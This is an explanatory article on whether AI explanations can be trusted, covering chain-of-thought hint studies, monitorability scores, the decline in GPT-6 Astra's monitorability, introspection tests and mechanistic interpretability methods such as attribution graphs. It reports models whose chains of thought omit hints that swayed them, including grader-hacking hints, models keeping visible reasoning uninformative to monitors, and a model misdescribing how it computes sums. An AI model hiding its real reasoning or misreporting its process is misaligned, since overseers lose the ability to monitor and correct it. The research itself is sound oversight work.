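According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biases, such as a supposed expert's opinion, to models' prompts in 2023. They found that these biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used exam questions and six kinds of hint:

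- Sycophancy: someone suggests an answer.
- Consistency: the conversation shows the hinted answer as the model's own earlier choice.
- Visual pattern: a mark appears next to the hinted option.
- Metadata: the answer is in data attached to the question.
- Grader hacking: the answer is in the code that will mark the response.
- Unethical information: a message offers an answer from unauthorised access.

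Young reports that when the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete.

Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 percent of the runs with a hint. The chain acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training type predicted the rate better than model size did. The chains acknowledged consistency hints least often, at 35.5 percent, followed by sycophancy hints at 53.9 percent.

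These percentages are less precise than they look, because someone has to decide whether a chain acknowledges a hint. "The user suggests D, but I should check" mentions the hint without giving it as a reason. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for sycophancy hints some of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance.

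Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. He takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence but suppress mention of it in the answer. A keyword search cannot establish this, because final answers are shorter and have less room for side remarks. Still, the gap is a problem for the insurer's customer, who may see only the final answer.

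### How much an incomplete chain is worth

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but think they are still worth reading. They distinguish between a model's tendency to write out its reasoning and its need to do so. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without mentioning it. On a complicated task with many dependent steps, a Transformer has to write out its reasoning because it needs the chain as working memory. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise cites earlier research in which difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

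On this view, we can learn little about hard tasks from low scores in hint tests. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. The part of the reasoning that must pass through the chain may look harmless while the rest stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. And as models learn to do more between one token and the next, fewer tasks will require a chain.

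Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard. A model doing a long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not entirely faithful to the computation, but any reader who knows that fact can still follow it. The researchers prefer to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated on a programming test. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first model's chain of thought.

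Their score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

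Guan and colleagues also improve the hint test. Because models choose tokens at random, an answer can change even if the hint has no effect, so the researchers ask the model each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model chooses the hinted answer 65 percent of the time with the hint and 20 percent without it, the effect is 45 percentage points. About 69 percent (0.45 / 0.65) of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint are therefore due to it. The model would have given the others anyway, so a chain that does not mention the hint in those cases has not necessarily left anything out.

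Chance alone will make a hint appear to have a positive effect on about half of the questions where it does nothing. To keep such questions from distorting the score, the researchers use 60 percent of the runs to decide which questions count and the rest to measure monitorability. With this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability during one of OpenAI's training runs turned out to be noise.

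In December 2025, OpenAI reported results from 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Monitors that read chains of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains were easier to monitor. Monitorability did not noticeably decline over two large training runs, though two runs are a small sample. It was very low in one environment designed to reveal reasoning about sycophancy. OpenAI has since published most of its test data, and other developers can report comparable results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, finds that Beam matches GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on tests of whether a monitor can identify the steps a model took.

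The hint studies and the monitorability results are compatible because a chain of thought can be reliable enough for one use but not for another. A company that screens a million conversations for misconduct benefits from a monitor that catches 80 percent of it. But someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer cannot tell whether that answer is among the 20 percent that the monitor would miss.

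### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

As late as March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought were less likely to contain incriminating information.

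OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to chains that are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap between the two models narrows when researchers compare chains of similar length, and in several environments it largely closes. In two environments, it remains even for long chains. The planted influence shifts Astra's answers in these two, but the rationale in the chain appears independent of it. Turpin and colleagues described this kind of omission in 2023.

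Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task a model can manage without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold. This is a bigger problem for relying on chains than their shorter length. Developers could ask for longer chains, but the argument from working memory applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without a chain. A model may also be able to keep its visible reasoning uninformative, so a harmless-looking chain does not prove that the behaviour was harmless.

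Monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers, however, did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, in some tests because Astra's answers cited the planted influence more often. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more reliably, and gave this as its reason for releasing the model despite the decline. It still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

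Future model designs could further reduce the need for written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Looping lets the model take more consecutive steps without writing any text. The experts who spoke to Fortune mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. They were less worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

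### Can a model report its internal state?

Researchers can also plant an influence directly in a model's activations, rather than in the prompt as the hint test does, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "all capitals", he recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then told the model that someone might inject a "thought", added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

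In a successful run, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately wrote that it noticed an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. The model could not have inferred the injection from the text, because the injection had not yet affected it. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best-performing models, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey used the right layer and strength. He writes that failures "remain the norm". He also cautions that the models may have made up the details they added, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

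Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report on its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the state internally, rather than just having a tendency to produce a certain word. His experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

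*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows why the last condition matters. If researchers inject the concept "bread" by pushing a model's activations towards it, it is no surprise when the model writes "bread". Detecting the injection is harder, because the model has to answer differently depending on whether researchers have injected a concept. Of the 500 concepts in this study, the model detected 242 at least 32 percent of the time and the other 258 less often.

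The wording of the question also strongly affects the answer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, it detected 39.9 percent of injections, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task easier to score by injecting a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and asking the model to give the position or answer "none". Three open-weight models found the right position 44, 54 and 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of cases. These averages overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers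 kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary tests. The results also varied widely. When the positions were labelled with digits in random order, one model correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of the runs without an injection.

Some critics think that such models merely detect that something is unusual, or lean towards answering "yes". A bias towards "yes" would not help a model pick the right position out of ten. Zou and colleagues reply to the first objection that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions. They also found small groups of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that influence whether the model reports a change. Replacing these heads' output with that from an undisturbed run suppressed the reports, which is good evidence that the reports depend on the internal state.

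None of this shows that a model can report why it gave an ordinary answer. An injected concept is a single, artificially strong disturbance, and researchers prompt the model to look for one. Without such help, models can misdescribe even simple calculations. Claude, for example, described adding two numbers by the method taught in school, although its internal steps were different.

### Using the text in an inquiry

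When a chain of thought leaves out a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no effect, even though a mention can be strong evidence that it did. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the outdated brochure caused the insurer's chatbot to give the wrong answer about floods. In test runs, the chain of thought mentions the brochure in 40 percent of cases where the brochure determined the answer and in 2 percent of cases where it did not. (Both figures are invented, though 40 percent is within the range of the hint studies.) If the investigator initially puts the chance that the brochure was the cause at 50 percent, a mention raises it to about 95 percent, while an omission lowers it only to 38 percent.

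The investigator can also use the mention to design a test, running the question repeatedly with the old brochure and with the current one and comparing the answers. That experiment is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself. The steps of a long calculation deserve more trust than a stated motive, because the model probably needed them to reach the result and she can check each one for errors.

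An explanation the customer requests afterwards is less useful. OpenAI tested follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way. The new chains of thought that models wrote before replying helped monitors considerably, but the replies alone helped less. An investigator can use such a reply to decide what to test, but should not record it as the cause.

She also needs the original chain, which she may not be able to get. Even Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluated Astra before its release, had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains. Asking the chatbot the customer's question again produces a new answer and a new chain, with different random choices. If the company didn't log the reasoning text at the time, the chain that led to the wrong answer is lost.

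## Mechanistic explanation and how it differs from post-hoc explanation

An investigator who has a model's weights and the text of a conversation can run the text through the model again, record the activations, and change some of them to see how this affects the answer. She does not have to rely on what the model writes about itself. Researchers who explain models this way call their field mechanistic interpretability.

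### What a mechanistic explanation must supply

A mechanistic explanation has to name the parts that produce an output, state what each part does, and show how the parts connect. It also has to predict what will happen to the output if someone changes one of the parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, which works much the same way for a neural network as for an engine. Engineers take the object apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or divide the object differently.

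Mechanistic and post-hoc explanations differ in what they explain and how analysts test them. The difference is not timing, despite the term "post-hoc", since researchers also produce mechanistic explanations after training. A SHAP report describes the relation between a model's input and output, so an analyst can test it by changing the input. A mechanistic explanation describes the steps in between, and an analyst tests it by changing those steps while keeping the input the same. Integrated gradients uses the model's weights but is still not mechanistic, because it does not explain the intermediate steps.

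Atakishiyev and colleagues draw a similar line between explaining a model's predictions and explaining its inner workings. Sharkey and colleagues instead distinguish attribution methods, which aim to explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic work, which aims to explain how it solves a general class of problems. That distinction fits poorly with some of the best-known mechanistic work, including the attribution graphs described below, which explain one output at a time.

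### Activation patching

The simplest mechanistic method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a good model completes with "Austin", and the same prompt with Oakland, which it completes with "Sacramento":

1. The researcher runs the Oakland prompt and saves all the activations.
2. She runs the Dallas prompt, but at one layer and one token she overwrites the activations with those saved from the Oakland run.
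3. She measures how far the output has moved from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".
4. She repeats this for other layers and tokens.

A common way to score the result is

effect = (d_patched − d_Dallas) / (d_Oakland − d_Dallas)

where d is the logarithm of the probability of "Sacramento" minus the logarithm of the probability of "Austin". If d is −6 in the Dallas run, 6 in the Oakland run and 3 in the patched run, the effect is 9/12, or 0.75.

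Some large effects are trivial. Patching the city's token in the first layer simply replaces Dallas with Oakland, and patching the final token in the last layer simply replaces the answer. The informative results come from patching between these points, where the model has processed the city but not yet computed an answer.

Patching shows where the relevant information is, but not what it is. A vector copied from a middle layer might contain "California", "Sacramento" or "Oakland", along with the sentence's grammar and the fact that the answer should be a capital. Sharkey and colleagues report that whole layers seem too coarse a unit. Single neurons are finer, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers dispute how serious a problem this is.

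### Sparse autoencoders

A likely reason for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together, because two at once would combine into a direction between them.

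A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to separate such patterns. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc, W_dec, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each entry of f says how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's pattern of activations. In the basic version, training minimises the loss

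L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets its price. (The columns of W_dec must have a fixed length. Otherwise training could avoid the charge by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the columns.)

Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild a vector with a squared error of 0.05, using features whose activations add up to 9, or with an error of 0.30, using activations that add up to 4. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.95 and 0.70, so training favours the option with the smaller activations. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.14 and 0.34, so training favours the more accurate option. The researcher's choice of λ therefore affects which features she finds. Some versions drop the penalty on activations and keep only a fixed number of features for each token, such as the 32 most active.

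The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, by reading the passages in which it is most active or having a language model do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), published by Anthropic's interpretability team on the Transformer Circuits Thread site, reported many readable features from a one-layer language model. Researchers can add a feature's pattern to the activations or remove it, which is far more selective than patching a whole vector. They still don't know how the features connect.

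### Attribution graphs

Autoencoder features make it hard to trace connections because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain, a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each of which responds non-linearly to its input. They instead use a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a layer's feed-forward part and imitates that part's output, using a wider set of units, few of which are active at once. The researchers can then study the connections between these units instead of the neurons.

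Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a whole model. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ over k ≤ l of W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ

xˡ is layer l's input vector, aˡ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷˡ approximates the real feed-forward output yˡ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The loss is again a squared error, ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. This penalty levels off for features that are already strongly active. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

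The researchers put these features in place of the model's neurons and call the result a replacement model. It makes errors, so to study a particular prompt they correct it in two ways. They add the missing part of each feed-forward output as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It also has a convenient property, which is that one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

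influence of s on t = aₛ × w(s→t)

In this formula, aₛ is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. All the influences on t add up to its activation before the threshold is applied.

An attribution graph shows the active features as points and their influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the points and arrows that contribute little. With default settings, this cuts the number of points about tenfold while reducing the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the same features in the original model.

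### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. An attribution method that scores the words of the prompt cannot distinguish these possibilities, since "Dallas" and "capital" would matter in both cases.

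In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital, and together with the Texas features these promote "Austin". The graph also contains connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them. To suppress a group, they set its activations to a negative multiple of their original values, which is stronger than switching it off.

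| Change in the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas features weaken, the features for naming a capital hardly change, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, and the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
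| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they took the California features from a run of the Oakland prompt. They made similar swaps with places that are not US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention.

The swap to California is the most informative test because the prompt still says Dallas. If the answer depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features would not produce Sacramento. However, the experiment does not establish how much that link contributes in an ordinary run, since a strong intervention on the Texas features could overpower it.

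### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The attribution graph shows a quite different method. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. A parallel path works out only the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the 95 in the conversation where the model explained itself, so the model's explanation and the graph are accounts of the same calculation.

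Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. That answer alone would not refute the model's own account, because a pupil who misread the 6 as a 9 would also get 98 by carrying (39 + 59). The surviving size estimate is better evidence, as one would expect it if the two paths run in parallel.

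The graph also did not always predict the model's exact answer, although it correctly predicted which part of the calculation would break. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, the sum of 36 and 56, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures.

As further evidence, the addition-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, when the model predicts the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The citation gives volume 36, and the year before the first volume was 1959, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

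Lindsey and colleagues say the model describes a method it doesn't use because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them through separate adjustments to its weights. Its explanations therefore don't have to match its method.

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, whereas no such complete check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request". Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes when they labelled features from examples of ordinary text alone. For instance, they took an addition-table feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5".

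### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the replacement model, without its prompt-specific corrections, imitates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in 50 percent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised error in rebuilding the feed-forward outputs was 21.7 percent.

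The graph sometimes leaves out the part of the computation that matters. In one test, the researchers asked the model for a program to steal passwords and scrambled the spelling of the request. The model refused, but nearly all the points in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Attention leaves a larger gap, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model and so cannot explain why a token draws on one part of the text rather than another. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model answered B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found features by hand that mark the correct option. Experiments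 confirmed that these features mattered, but the researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

This would probably be a serious problem in the insurer's case, where the investigator wants to know why the chatbot used the old brochure instead of the policy.

Inactive features are a further difficulty because the graphs omit them by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active unless other features, such as those for a famous name, suppress them. The model may invent a fact because these features were inactive.

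Neuronpedia, a site with tools for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Is the replacement model just another explainer?

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because a second model built to explain the first may not be faithful to it. This objection seems to apply to replacement models too, and researchers simplify them further before they publish a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even if a replacement model perfectly reproduced the original's activations on the training text, the two models might still work differently.

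For example, for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but less accurate if the original model builds up the concept over several layers.

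The experiment answers this objection because it is run on the original model, and the replacement model only suggests what to test. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself produced "Sacramento". An unfaithful graph would tend to predict the wrong result, and the researchers would find out. The objection still applies to graphs published without such an experiment.

The strength of the reply depends on how demanding the experiments are, and many are fairly coarse. Lindsey and colleagues usually change whole groups of features and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. They often try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in the layers where they intervene, so agreement there is worthless as evidence. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

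More systematic checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graphs with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy in outline than in detail, and more trustworthy for short chains of steps than for long ones.

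Testing a model's internals can also reveal behaviour that tests using altered inputs miss. The biased program that Slack and colleagues built detected altered inputs and sent them to a harmless classifier, so LIME and SHAP could miss its bias. An investigator with access to the program's internals could expose this second classifier by reversing the detector's output on a real, unaltered case, but she would first have to find the detector.

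### Readable features in random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

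A language model wrote descriptions of 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, basing each description on passages in which the feature was active. The model was then given new passages with certain tokens marked, and had to predict from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. If its predictions are accurate, the description is informative. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, scored close to chance.

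Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure an autoencoder finds in a random network may come from the text the network processes. Any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve that pattern. An autoencoder could then find a feature that is active only on the word "Paris", and a language model could describe it perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. A readable feature alone is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a computation.

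But the features differ in ways the scores don't capture. In the trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, while in the random models, features in every layer respond to only one or a few tokens. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games did distinguish trained from random versions, and Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in their smallest models. They conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a random model.

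Interventions provide another answer. A random model completes the Dallas prompt with nonsense, so researchers have no "Austin" to change into "Sacramento". The result undermines claims based on labels alone, but it barely weakens the Dallas and addition cases, where the researchers changed the features and the answers changed accordingly.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a customer's message is about flooding, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

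A probe uses a model's internal activations, but on its own it is closer to a post-hoc explanation because it identifies a part of the model without showing that the output depends on that part. Researchers can begin a mechanistic explanation by changing the activations the probe reads and checking whether the output changes.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer method from Anthropic combines reading and changing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. It needs no replacement model. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute a single table of numbers:

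Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the vector at the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much the second vector changes when the first changes slightly. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, they multiply it by Jℓ and convert the result into token scores, as the model does after its last layer.

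Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

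On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers directly. This suggests that the "ant" direction does not already contain some "6", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

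The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. It does not map the connections between concepts, which an attribution graph tries to do, so its explanation is less complete. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside account of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens can express. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

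The researchers also used the method to measure how much of what a probe detects affects the answer. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, they built a probe for the missing concept, such as "China", and split it into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part typically held about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the first part fixed. Most of what these probes detected therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

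An experiment with a Spanish passage shows that a representation can be used for one task and "unused" for another. The lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or say whether the language changed partway through. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

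The model must use information about the language to continue a Spanish passage in Spanish, so it evidently also holds that information in another form. When a swap has no effect, researchers can rule out only the representation they changed for the task they tested.

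## How much of a large model can be read

The experiments on Dallas and the spider each explain one small calculation. To read a whole model this way, researchers need parts with their own meaning. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are the units the network itself uses. For several years, however, most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts too thoroughly to be worth reading, and this became one of the main technical reasons for calling language models black boxes. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped to establish this view, but on 15 October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely mistaken.

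### Superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

This can cause errors when more than one concept is present, as in the earlier example of two neurons and three concepts 120 degrees apart. To read how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the coordinates of that concept's direction and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network makes no error. If the first and second concepts are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network registers both at half their strength.

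A layer of 4,000 neurons could represent many more than 4,000 concepts, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their typical overlap is about 0.016 instead of 0.5. Even when 100 concepts are present at once, the others typically change the reading of any one concept by only about 0.16.

If a network packs several concepts into each neuron, its individual neurons reveal very little. Many other arrangements would work almost as well, so which concepts share a neuron is close to accidental. Researchers would first have to separate the concepts with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and would then be studying an approximation of the original. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that it is hard to certify that a model is safe without knowing why its arithmetic leads to its behaviour.

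However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. A network with more concepts than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a network with enough neurons for all its concepts can have them too. Suppose two neurons represent only two concepts, the first concept as the activations (1, 1) and the second as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

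### The evidence against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later explained the example to a wider audience. The researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the model's last layer.

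Two projects in 2023 found most of the neurons they studied in language models hard to explain. In one, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activation from token to token. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

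Much of the field then turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find, with mixed results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. In practical tasks such as lie detection, methods using these features generally did no better than simpler ones.

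### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases are the important evidence because they test whether the neuron responds to new V-shaped pictures and ignores others, whereas any two pictures have something in common. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata made clear in a revision on 30 October that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

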